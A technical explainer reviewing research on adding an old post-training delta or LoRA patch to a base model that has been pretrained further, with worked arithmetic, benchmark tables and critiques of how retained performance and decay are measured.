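# How post-training deltas decay when the base model is pretrained further

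## What a post-training delta is and how its decay is measured

A post-training delta is the difference between the weights of a chat assistant and the weights of the base model its developer built it from. Weights are the adjustable numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, that determine what the network computes. Developers keep training their base models on new text, which leaves assistants built from older versions out of date. Adding the old delta to the new base produces an up-to-date assistant at almost no cost, but the result is often somewhat worse than a fresh round of post-training would have produced, and occasionally useless.

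A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer them, normally in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of responses and a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a separate reward model to those judgements and then trains the assistant to score well on it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Many recent models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic and coding tasks.

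Continued pretraining uses the same loss as the original pretraining, the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, on new text such as recent news, Turkish or medical journals. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) found that next-token training on raw text erodes what the model learned in post-training, so developers do better to apply it to the base model than to the assistant. The result is a drifted base, which has the new knowledge but still needs to be turned into an assistant.

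### The operation

The shortcut is one line of arithmetic:

θ_new = θ_drifted + α(θ_post − θ_base)

θ_base is the original base and θ_post the donor, the assistant made from it. θ_drifted is the base after continued pretraining. The scale factor α sets how strongly to apply the delta, with 1 as full strength. Take a toy network with two weights. The base is (1.00, 2.00) and the donor (1.10, 1.70), so the delta is (0.10, −0.30). Further pretraining moves the base to (1.00, 2.20). Adding the delta at full strength gives (1.10, 1.90), and at half strength (1.05, 2.05). Had the base not moved at all, full strength would simply give back the donor. The models must share an architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

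*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea. It subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, called the result a task vector, and chose the scale factor by trying values on held-out data. It mostly added these vectors back to the same base. Later papers do the same subtraction but add the result to a changed base, and they use different names for it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) call it a "chat vector" in *Chat Vector*, whose main case was Llama 2 after further pretraining in Chinese. Jindal and colleagues call it an "instruction residual", and Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) call it a "diff vector" in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*.

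People reuse post-training deltas mainly to save money. Jindal and colleagues cite ten million hand-annotated examples behind the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. RLHF also requires running several large models at once and, as Huang and colleagues point out, is prone to instability. Reuse is often the only option, because Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their Llama and Qwen assistants but not the post-training data. A university group that has trained the Llama base on Turkish therefore cannot repeat Meta's post-training, but it can get the delta by subtracting the original base's weights from the assistant's. New bases also arrive quickly, at a pace that *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as almost monthly.

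### Why an old delta stops fitting

All of this assumes, as Lin and colleagues state explicitly, that the same post-training would shift the old and new base models by about the same amount in about the same directions. Let Δ be the old delta, and let Δ* be the delta that post-training the drifted base directly would produce. The assumption is then Δ* ≈ Δ, and its error is R = Δ* − Δ.

A short expansion shows what a given R costs. Let L be the post-training loss, the quantity that post-training pushes down. Direct post-training ends at θ* = θ_drifted + Δ*, close to a minimum of L. Adding the old delta at full strength ends at θ* − R instead. To second order,

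L(θ* − R) ≈ L(θ*) − gᵀR + ½RᵀHR

where g is the slope of the loss at θ* and H its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the excess loss from using the old delta is about ½RᵀHR. An error along a direction in which the loss is flat costs next to nothing. An error of the same length along a sharply curved direction can ruin the model.

Suppose the toy network's loss curves a hundred times more sharply in the first weight than in the second (H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal), and the donor at (1.10, 1.70) is exactly at the minimum. In the example, the base drifted by 0.20 in the second weight, so the sum is (1.10, 1.90) and its excess loss is ½ × 1 × 0.20², or 0.02. If the base instead drifts by 0.20 in the first weight, to (1.20, 2.00), the sum is (1.30, 1.70) and its excess loss is ½ × 100 × 0.20², or 2. In this second case, adding the delta is worse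 than leaving it out, because that drifted base has an excess loss of only 0.545 without the delta.

The toy model has a single minimum, so direct post-training always returns to the donor's weights, and R is the whole drift with its sign reversed. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, and training can settle closer to where it started. *DisTaC* (2025), a paper on model merging, gives the general form for small updates as Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g, where g is the slope and H the curvature, this time taken at the base where post-training starts. Moving the base can change both, and the right delta changes with them.

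So a token count is only a rough measure of drift. A billion tokens of text much like the original pretraining data might barely move the weights along the sharply curved directions, while a smaller amount in an unfamiliar language might move them further. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports that two stretches of pretraining moved the weights of the open model Olmo-3 7B by 37 to 38% of their norm, supervised fine-tuning by about 15%, and preference training by 0.1% or less. The paper also compares, to second order, how much each update changed the model's next-token predictions with the effect of a random weight change of the same length. The pretraining updates changed predictions about as much as random ones did, supervised fine-tuning five times as much, and DPO, across several model families, between roughly 400 and 23,000 times as much.

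This is partly good news for reuse, since pretraining does not seem to move the weights disproportionately along the sensitive directions. But the increase in loss grows with the square of the distance. A drift of 37% is 370 times as large as a preference update of 0.1%, and 370 squared is about 137,000, far more than even the highest of those ratios. The comparison is loose because Shiromani measured curvature on a general mix of web, chat, math and code text, while the argument above needs the curvature of the post-training loss. A few hundred million tokens of continued pretraining may also move a model much less than those stretches did.

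The expansion becomes doubtful at such distances. In *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023), a second-order expansion was an acceptable approximation for weight changes of around 1%. Continued pretraining can change weights by well over 1%, and *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) raises the possibility that these larger updates move a model out of the low-loss region where adding weights works.

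The usual test of whether two models share such a region is linear mode connectivity, which holds when every model on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as the two endpoints. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measures the barrier between two models as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the endpoints, and counts them as connected if the barrier is under 2%. Lin and colleagues suggest that deltas transfer best between bases connected in this way, and their experiments on OLMo 2 checkpoints include distant pairs where an old delta hurts performance.

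Some of an old delta may be worth keeping even when the whole is not. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, keep only the entries of Δ that have the same sign as the corresponding entries of Δ*. Finding Δ* requires doing the training, so their practical method estimates its signs from the gradient of the loss on a handful of labelled examples. For a small enough step, each entry kept lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, which adding all of Δ does not guarantee.

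### Two yardsticks

One can compare the new assistant with the donor or with the result of direct post-training. Comparison with the donor is meant to show what was lost in transfer. It needs no extra training, because the donor already exists, but it mixes decay of the delta with the effects of continued pretraining on the base. If the new text improved the base at arithmetic, the new assistant can match the donor's arithmetic score even though part of the delta's effect is gone. Comparison with direct post-training shows what a developer gives up by not running it again. Developers need this comparison to decide whether to retrain, but it requires running the training at least once.

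*Heirloom* (2026), which studies how to carry a phone user's personal fine-tuning across base-model updates, uses both. Its delta is an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Copying the old adapter onto a refreshed Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Training the new model to reproduce the old one's behaviour instead brought accuracy within 0.8 points of the old personal model and 0.2 points of a model retrained on labelled data, and neither gap was distinguishable from zero. The refresh changed the position encoding as well as the weights, so further training may not account for the whole 7.2-point drop.

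The second yardstick becomes easier to compare across cases as a retained share, which is not a standard measure in the literature:

retained share = (score with old delta − score of drifted base) / (score after direct post-training − score of drifted base)

Suppose a drifted base scores 30 on a test, 65 with the old delta and 80 after direct post-training. The old delta adds 35 points and direct post-training adds 50, so the retained share is 70%. If the donor had scored 70, the loss in transfer would be only 5 points, and reporting that figure alone would make reusing the old delta look better than it is. A negative share means the old delta made the base worse.

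Ilharco and colleagues used a simpler ratio, dividing the edited model's accuracy by the fine-tuned model's. Here that would be 65/80, or 81%, but this counts the 30 points the base could score without the delta as part of the delta's effect. Cao and colleagues predict the new assistant's score by adding the donor's gain over its own base to the new base's score, then check how closely the actual scores match. Because this method uses the donor's gain as the benchmark, it cannot show whether retraining would have done better.

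The retained share is also unreliable where post-training hardly changes a score, because the denominator is small and a point of noise can move the result by tens of percentage points. A more serious problem is that it can mistake a difference between post-training recipes for decay. When Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 delta to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base, the result averaged about 95% of the score of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. They note that Meta's newer post-training was also more comprehensive, which could account for the missing 5%. In the invented case, suppose that the 80 came from a better recipe and that the old recipe, run again on the drifted base, would have reached only 70. The retained share is then 35/40, or 88%, and most of the apparent decay came from the improved recipe. Conversely, a small team that compares Meta's delta with its own modest fine-tuning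 may well get a share above 100%, mainly because its fine-tuning is weaker. Only experiments that apply the same data and procedure to both bases isolate decay.

### The recurring tests

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), has 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the response as written, while loose scoring ignores things like markdown asterisks or an introductory line. Either method can count individual instructions or whole prompts. GPT-4's four scores in 2023 ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%, so IFEval figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same scoring. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction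 Following* (2026).

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and about 1,000 of them are for testing. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure knowledge picked up in pretraining. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25%. Because MMLU is meant to measure pretraining knowledge, it is a poor detector of decay, and a model can lose much of its ability to hold a conversation and keep its MMLU score.

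Researchers usually measure chat quality by having a strong model grade the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that judge models tend to favour whichever answer comes first, and longer answers over better short ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 0 to 10. Such scores depend on the judge and its instructions, so they mean little outside the paper that reports them.

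An unsafe-response rate is the percentage of answers to a set of risky prompts that a classifier or judge model marks as harmful. Lower is better, but the retained share can still be calculated. If the drifted base gives 20% unsafe answers, and the rate falls to 8% with the old delta and 5% with direct post-training, the retained share is 12/15, or 80%. A model too damaged to write a coherent answer can also have a low unsafe-response rate, so the rate should be read alongside a test of whether the model is still useful.

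## Old task updates applied to newer versions of RoBERTa and Mistral

Researchers measured this kind of decay on narrow tasks before they measured it on assistants. Fine-tuning a model for a single task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, also produces a weight difference that researchers can add to a later base. Training such a task update takes little compute, so they can train it on both the old base and the new one with the same data and settings, which rarely happens with a whole assistant.

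### The first decay curve

The first decay curve comes from *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, by Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023). They started with RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 125 million weights, which was trained to fill in masked words and mostly used to classify text. They trained it further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, then news articles, for 12,500 steps each. Each stage used up to 13 billion tokens, with 2,048 sequences per step and up to 512 tokens per sequence.

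Before the biomedical pretraining, the researchers had fine-tuned the original RoBERTa on ChemProt, which involves identifying how a chemical and a protein in a sentence are related, and MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every 1,250 steps of pretraining, they applied each old task update to the current weights and tested the result. Accuracy fell quickly at first, then levelled off well above the same checkpoint's accuracy without the update. The pattern was the same whether the update covered every weight or was a small adapter.

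The training schedule may partly explain the plateau. The learning rate peaked after 750 steps and then declined, and Qin and colleagues found that the distance between successive checkpoints shrank as training went on. A curve plotted against steps would therefore flatten even if the damage per unit of distance stayed the same. The curve also compares the result with the donor and the untuned model, but not with fresh tuning of each checkpoint. Training on biomedical text should make RoBERTa better at ChemProt, so the gap between fresh tuning and the old update might have grown more than the curve suggests.

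The old updates still beat the untuned model after all four stages. They worked best on the fourth version, even though it had trained the longest. Its last stage was news, which Qin and colleagues suggest resembles RoBERTa's original data more than the other three domains do, so training on it reduced the mismatch. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same sequence of domains on Llama 3.1 8B, using an adapter tuned on MMLU questions and 48,000 sequences per domain instead of 25.6 million. The news version again did best. But news came last in both experiments, so the obvious check would be a run with news first.

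Qin and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity. They fine-tuned both the original RoBERTa and a biomedical checkpoint on ChemProt, then measured accuracy at 25 evenly spaced points on the straight line between their weights. Accuracy dipped slightly in the middle, by about the same amount whether the checkpoint had trained for 2,500 steps or 12,500. As a control, they trained a model of the same design from scratch, with a different random start and different text (Wikipedia and books). Accuracy dropped sharply at the midpoint between that model and RoBERTa, so starting from the same pretrained model seems to matter a great deal. The type of text mattered too, since the dip was larger for the version that had just finished training on reviews than for the one that went on to computer science and news.

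This supports Lin and colleagues' suggestion that deltas transfer best between connected bases, but it also shows that connectivity isn't enough. The old updates lost accuracy early in a run in which connectivity barely changed. This can happen because the connectivity test covers the line between two models that each had their own fine-tuning, and the new base with the old update doesn't lie on that line.

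A decayed update can still be a useful starting point for training. Qin and colleagues trained adapters for six tasks on the biomedical version. Starting from the old adapter for the same task, rather than from random values, raised average accuracy from 77.7% to 79.6% and made training converge faster.

### Old patches on Mistral, Llama and Gemma

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, applied the idea to larger models and dropped the retraining. Their updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction, or patch, BA. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the inner dimension they share is the rank. At rank 8, a patch for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B has about 21 million trainable numbers. They trained patches on the original Mistral, trained the base further on the OpenOrca dataset, and added the old patches at full strength.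 They also trained new patches on the updated base with the same task data, so a retained share can be calculated.

| Task | Updated base | With old patch | With fresh patch | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.46 | 90.24 | 90.67 | 87% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.91 | 96.10 | 96.22 | 99% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 74.75 | 88.73 | 89.20 | 97% |
| RTE (inference) | 75.09 | 89.17 | 89.89 | 95% |
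| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.06 | 85.01 | 86.05 | 91% |
| WNLI (inference) | 57.72 | 83.10 | 82.08 | 104% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 15.16 | 41.32 | 34.95 | 132% |

The losses are tiny. The old patch recovers the smallest share of fresh tuning's gain on BoolQ, but only because that gain is just 3.2 points, and the patch ends up less than half a point behind. Its win on GSM8K reflects weak fresh tuning at least as much as the patch's own quality. Further training had raised the base's score from 6.37 to 15.16, yet a fresh patch reached only 34.95, barely above the donor's 34.04. Khan and colleagues tuned on GSM8K for a single pass at a fixed learning rate, and a better recipe might well have beaten the old patch.

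For Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the only comparison is between the patched model and the donor. Most of the patched models' scores are within a point or two of the donor's, but some are further above or below. On WNLI, for instance, the patched Llama 2 scored 4 points lower than its donor and the patched Gemma 2 scored 5.5 points higher, but WNLI's public validation set has only 71 examples, so each answer is worth 1.4 points.

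A bigger reservation is that the "continued pretraining" was closer to supervised fine-tuning than to pretraining on raw text. All four datasets in the study (OpenOrca, SlimOrca, OpenPlatypus and AlpacaGPT4) are instruction data. OpenOrca's answers were written by GPT models, and its questions come from FLAN, a collection that includes versions of several of the test tasks. Training on these datasets pushed the base model towards the tasks, and Mistral's SST-2 score rose from 66.86 to 82.91 before anyone added a patch. The study doesn't test what happens when the new text is journals or a foreign language.

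Most of these updates to the base were themselves low-rank (rank 64), which restricts how the base can change. In one check, Khan and colleagues let OpenOrca training change every weight. The old patch then raised GSM8K from 20.55 to 41.24 and RTE from 75.09 to 90.61. They report no patches trained fresh on that base, so the retained share is unknown, but the gains clearly don't depend on a low-rank change to the base.

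### Is the mismatch negligible?

Khan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the patches work. It concerns the mismatch R = Δ* − Δ, where Δ is now the old patch and Δ* the fresh one. Their lemma holds that R is negligible next to θ′ + Δ, the updated base with the old patch added, because both patches have low rank while the base matrices have high rank. The proof uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions. It bounds the squared ratio of the two sizes by

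‖R‖² / ‖θ′ + Δ‖² ≤ (r_patch / r_base) × ν

According to the paper, the ranks in the fraction are around 10 and 100. The numerator of the factor ν is the largest squared sum of the two patches' singular values, and the denominator is the smallest squared gap between the base's singular values and the old patch's. This gap can be close to zero because large weight matrices usually have many small singular values. When it is, ν is very large and the bound guarantees very little.

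The measurements are more persuasive. On BoolQ, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is 16.80 for θ′ + Δ and 0.21 for R. Over four tasks, the first norm is on average 136 times as large as the second. For MRPC, R is reported to have a largest singular value of 0.14 and a Frobenius norm of 0.13, which is impossible for a single matrix, so either the two figures summarise different sets of matrices or one of them is wrong.

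Even if the ratio is accurate, it compares R with the full weights, and the sensible comparison is with the patch. Leaving out the patch is also an error, of size Δ*, and a rank-8 patch can be tiny next to the full weights too. By the lemma's reasoning that error would be negligible, yet it lowers the GSM8K score by about 20 points. Khan and colleagues don't report the size of the patch.

Suppose that the two patches have the same norm p and that the cosine of the angle between them is c. Then

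‖R‖ = p√(2 − 2c)

The published ratio R of 0.21 could come from two patches of norm 0.15 that are at right angles and so have nothing in common, or from two patches of norm 2.1 that have a cosine of 0.995 and differ by a tenth of their size.

A small R relative to the patch wouldn't prove that the patch can be reused either, since how much an error raises the loss also depends on the curvature of the loss in that direction. And a large R needn't mean decay, because two patches trained on the same base with different random seeds can differ a good deal and work equally well. The accuracy table is much better evidence for reuse than the lemma.

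Several of the same researchers later proposed another explanation in *The Blessing of Dimensionality* (Woodring, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes portability to near-orthogonality, the tendency of unrelated directions in a very high-dimensional space to be almost perpendicular. A patch that is nearly perpendicular to the drift overlaps little with it. Comparing the patch with the drift is a better starting point than comparing it with the whole base, though perpendicular weight changes can still interfere with each other inside a nonlinear network.

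### Several updates, and real releases

A user who keeps a patch for years will apply it to a base model that has changed many times. To test this case, Khan and colleagues trained Mistral on OpenOrca, OpenPlatypus, Alpaca and GPT4-LLM-Cleaned in turn, adding the original patches after each round.

| Task | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.11 | 96.22 | 96.33 | 96.10 |
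| BoolQ | 90.24 | 89.88 | 89.66 | 88.41 |
| WinoGrande | 85.01 | 84.37 | 85.08 | 80.19 |
| WNLI | 83.10 | 83.10 | 83.10 | 77.46 |
| GSM8K | 41.32 | 42.15 | 38.21 | 31.77 |

Khan and colleagues emphasise that the scores are stable, which is fair for the first three rounds. In the fourth, scores on every task except SST-2 fell by more than a point, and GSM8K fell below the donor's 34.04. Some of the decline was in the base model, whose WinoGrande score fell by 2.6 points in that round. But on GSM8K the base lost only 1.4 points, while the patched model lost 6.4.

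Drift probably accumulates across updates, since much the same data did far more harm as the fourth update than as the first. The fourth dataset, GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, is a filtered version of the data in AlpacaGPT4. When Khan and colleagues used AlpacaGPT4 as the only update, the patched model scored 84.93 on WinoGrande and 84.51 on WNLI, which makes it less likely that the fourth dataset was simply a bad one. However, the study tested only one sequence of updates in one order, without fresh patches after the later rounds.

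Old patches can lose much more performance when moved between commercial releases. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) moved LoRA patches from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, two public releases that it treats as stages of continued pretraining. Alibaba reported pretraining Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. With the old patch, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.03 on GSM8K, compared with 84.91 after fresh tuning and 80.97 for the donor, Qwen2-7B. A similar move between two versions of InternLM gave 39.50 against 79.61.

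The same Qwen update did little or no harm to some other abilities. An old coding patch scored 75.61 on the programming test HumanEval, slightly above the 75.00 from fresh tuning. Another patch, trained on a mix of commonsense tasks, scored 92.3 on ARC's easy science questions, compared with 92.9 from fresh tuning, but its BoolQ score fell from 73.1 on the old base to 18.1 on the new one. An average over tasks would hide this unevenness, which is hard to predict from the tasks themselves.

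Gu and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing activations inside the networks. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's knowledge. After fine-tuning for mathematics, the two Qwen versions had similar activations in the attention layers but noticeably different ones in the feed-forward layers. Qin and colleagues had similarly found that corresponding attention heads in RoBERTa kept their patterns through further pretraining.

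Gu and colleagues therefore changed how they trained the original patch, randomly switching off parts of the feed-forward layers so that the patch wouldn't depend too heavily on any of them. After the move to Qwen2.5, patches trained this way scored 84.61 on GSM8K, almost equal to fresh tuning, but recovered only to 63.3 on BoolQ. The method has to be applied when the patch is first trained, so someone who downloads a finished assistant can't add it afterward.

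An old adapter can be rescaled after training. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on OpenOrca, then combined the change in the base's weights with an old adapter for sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Adding both at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy. Multiplying the adapter by 1.9 and the base's change by 0.6 gave 77.2%, about the same as a new adapter. Their equations don't make clear whether they add the base's change to the old model or to one that already contains it. If the model already contains it, the change is counted twice, and the 35.6% doesn't measure ordinary reuse of the adapter.

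### From narrow tasks to assistants

The experiments with fresh tuning on both bases show that one update can keep almost all of its benefit when the base changes, while another of the same kind can lose most of it.

These scores may overstate how much of a task update survives, because part of what an update teaches is how to format an answer. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B without an adapter scored 26.2% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, although it gets roughly two-thirds of the questions right when its prompt includes worked examples. An old adapter could recover much of that gap by getting the model to reply in the expected format. Formatting problems may also explain some of the collapses. Guessing on BoolQ's yes/no questions should give about 50%, so a score of 18.1% suggests that the model often failed to produce an answer the scoring program would accept.

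None of these studies tested the abilities a general assistant needs, such as writing long replies, following several instructions at once and refusing harmful requests. Assistant behaviour may be more fragile than classification. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so a small disturbance changes its answer only in close cases, whereas a long reply involves hundreds of choices, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. But a full post-training delta also comes from much broader data than a patch for one task, which might make it sturdier. Results on sentiment or pronouns can't show which effect is larger.

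Average accuracy can also understate how much has changed for a particular user. In *Heirloom*, copying a personal adapter to a refreshed Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. It made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong, but new correct answers elsewhere offset part of the loss. Such changes are an annoyance in film tagging, but an assistant that changed in the same way could start complying with some harmful requests it used to refuse while its overall refusal rate hardly moved.

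## Llama 3 after up to one billion tokens of news

Jindal and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base on recent news, then added the whole delta from Meta's Llama 3 assistant at full strength. They presented a version of the work at an ICML 2025 workshop as *Keep the Alignment, Skip the Overhead*. Their test is closer to what the developer of an assistant would do than those of Qin and colleagues, who trained their base on raw text but transferred only narrow task updates, and Khan and colleagues, who updated their base with instruction data.

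The team scraped about two million articles published between December 2023 and September 2024 to find text that the models hadn't seen. The articles averaged 650 tokens each, for a total of about 1.3 billion. The team tested the model after 100 million, 500 million and one billion tokens. For comparison, they trained the finished assistant on the same news. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model met every instruction, under strict scoring.

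| Model | No news | 100M tokens | 500M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Base with delta | 35.3 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| Assistant trained on the news | 35.3 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 22.6 |

With the old delta added, the base model trained further on news did as well as the original assistant at every stage. It passed 203 of IFEval's 541 prompts under strict scoring, compared with 191 for the original assistant, a difference about as large as chance alone could produce. Training the assistant directly on news reduced its score from 191 prompts to 122, a loss of nearly 13 percentage points. Jindal and colleagues report a loss of 10 points, but their figure averages IFEval with MMLU, GSM8K and a harder version of MMLU.

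The two methods are more alike than they look. Let D be the change that news training makes to the base's weights. Then

θ_base + D + Δ = θ_post + D

so adding the delta to the drifted base gives exactly the same model as adding the base's news update to the donor. Both methods therefore end with the donor plus a news update, and they differ only in which model learned the update. A likely reason for the gap is that an assistant's habits make it worse at predicting news articles, so next-token training on the assistant wears those habits away. The base has no such habits to lose, and its update contains no push against them.

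### Right answers in the wrong format

GSM8K scores show a loss that IFEval scores did not. Each reference solution in GSM8K ends with four hash signs and the answer, as in "#### 18", and Jindal and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt before each question. The test software scores replies under a strict rule and a flexible one. In the source code of XTuner, a training toolkit with the same two options, the strict rule accepts a number only after the hash signs, while the flexible rule takes the last number in the reply. If the correct answer is 18, the reply "She makes $18" passes the flexible rule but fails the strict one.

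| Model | Rule | No news | 100M tokens | 500M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | flexible | 49.6 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| Base | strict | 49.2 | 34.0 | 36.6 | 39.0 |
| Base with delta | flexible | 75.1 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| Base with delta | strict | 75.0 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 49.5 |
| Assistant trained on the news | flexible | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Assistant trained on the news | strict | 75.0 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.4 |

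The delta preserved the arithmetic almost perfectly, but a quarter to more than a third of the correct answers no longer came in the required format. On this one measure, the assistant trained directly on news did better than the drifted base with the delta. None of this is visible in the average of the paper's 16 scores, which is 62.9 for the donor and 63.1 for the drifted base with the delta after a billion tokens.

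Much of the drop in the strict score began in the base model, before any delta was added. The base initially put nearly all its correct answers in the right format. After 100 million tokens of news, its strict score had fallen by 15 points, while its flexible score had barely changed. In another experiment in the paper, which supports this reading, Jindal and colleagues added the same Llama 3 delta to DocChat, a model Cerebras made by fine-tuning the Llama 3 base on question-answering data. The result scored 78.5 under the flexible rule and 77.5 under the strict one, so adding a delta to a changed base doesn't by itself break the format.

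But the delta also made the problem worse. On the original base, it adds about 26 points under either rule. On the drifted bases, it still adds 26 or 27 points under the flexible rule, but only 12.9, 18.7 and 10.5 under the strict one. After a billion tokens, roughly one in six of the drifted base's correct answers lacked the marker, compared with one in three when the delta was added. Post-training teaches a model to reply conversationally, which may outweigh the examples in the prompt once news training has weakened the base's tendency to copy them. The paper doesn't reproduce any of the replies needed to check this.

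One possible cause is that GSM8K's marker, four hash signs in a row, is rare in news. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributes catastrophic forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that never occur in the new data. A token's output embedding is the row of weights that a model uses to score it as the next token. Training raises the score of the token that actually comes next and lowers the others, so it only lowers the score of a token that never appears. However, the paper's experiments used Korean, code, mathematics and instruction data, and nobody seems to have tested the idea on GSM8K's marker.

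Two findings count against a simple version of this explanation. First, the gap between the base model's two scores narrowed from 14 points to 8 as it was trained on more news, whereas steady erosion of the marker would have widened it. Second, Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tried to undo forgetting in 14 pairs of base and derived models by giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty. This recovered less than 10% of the lost ability to predict web text. Adding a temperature, which makes all the model's predictions more or less confident, raised the figure to up to 36%, but the same correction also recovered 29% of the loss in a model that Yang had damaged at random. A single marker could still be an exception to this pattern.

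IFEval probably didn't detect the loss because its prompts give each requirement in words, while the GSM8K prompt shows the format only by example. A model can keep the ability to follow a stated rule and still get worse at copying a pattern. This matters when a program reads the answer by looking for the hash signs, because it will miss a correct number that a person would find in the sentence.

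Other work has found the same kind of damage. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the Qwen2.5 base trained further on code or mathematics with the general model. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training but got wrong afterward, correcting for lucky guesses. Forgetting was low to moderate overall, greater in the mathematics models and smaller in larger models. But when they read the errors by hand, they found that the models followed formats and constraints less well. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue with code, often containing further answers. Examples in the prompt reduced the problem in these models, but five examples weren't enough for Llama 3 after training on news.

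Studies of forgetting rarely measure whether a model's output keeps its format. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) list 13 earlier studies and credit only one with doing so. Their test suite measures what a model can do separately from how reliably it carries out instructions, and counts how often a program can parse the reply. They applied it to supervised fine-tuning and preference training in law and medicine, so their results don't cover training on raw domain text. The results do show that standard tests can easily miss damage. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model tuned on legal data gained 0.7% on IFEval while its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

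### How much the news experiment can show

Jindal and colleagues never post-trained the drifted base directly, which is the main gap in their study. They conclude that a developer can skip this step based on comparisons with the donor, so the retained share can't be calculated. Fresh post-training might have produced an IFEval score of 37% or 45%. It would very likely have restored the GSM8K answer format if its data included answers in that format.

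The experiment used only news, which resembles much of what Llama 3 read in pretraining. The base model's average over all 16 scores fell only from 51.6 to 51.4, so the experiment tests mild drift despite the large token count. That count is also slightly uncertain, because a cost estimate in the appendix assumes five passes over the 100 million tokens. None of the benchmarks tested knowledge of the news, so the study doesn't show that the new assistant knew more about 2024 than the old one. The benchmarks also didn't cover refusals of harmful requests, which further training can also weaken.

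The IFEval scores are low for a different reason, probably the test set-up. Assistants are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation. Jindal and colleagues tested with lm-evaluation-harness, which adds these markers only if the tester sets a flag, according to its guide *Chat Templates*. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tanliboy reported strict IFEval scores for the Llama 3.1 assistant of 44.6% without the flag and 73.2% with it. Jindal and colleagues report 35.5% for that model, so they very likely tested without the markers.

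If so, they measured how well the models follow instructions in plain text, which isn't how people use an assistant. With the markers on, the donor might score twice as high, so its score could fall further. News articles also don't contain the markers, so if forgetting does concentrate in tokens that the new text lacks, a test without the markers would miss some of the damage.

The MMLU results are also odd. The donor scored 63.8, and the drifted base with the delta scored between 67.2 and 67.7. That rise of 3.4 to 3.9 points is far more than chance would produce on so large a test, and all of it had appeared by 100 million tokens. It is hard to see why training on news would improve answers on subjects like chemistry and law so quickly and then stop, though it might teach the model some facts.

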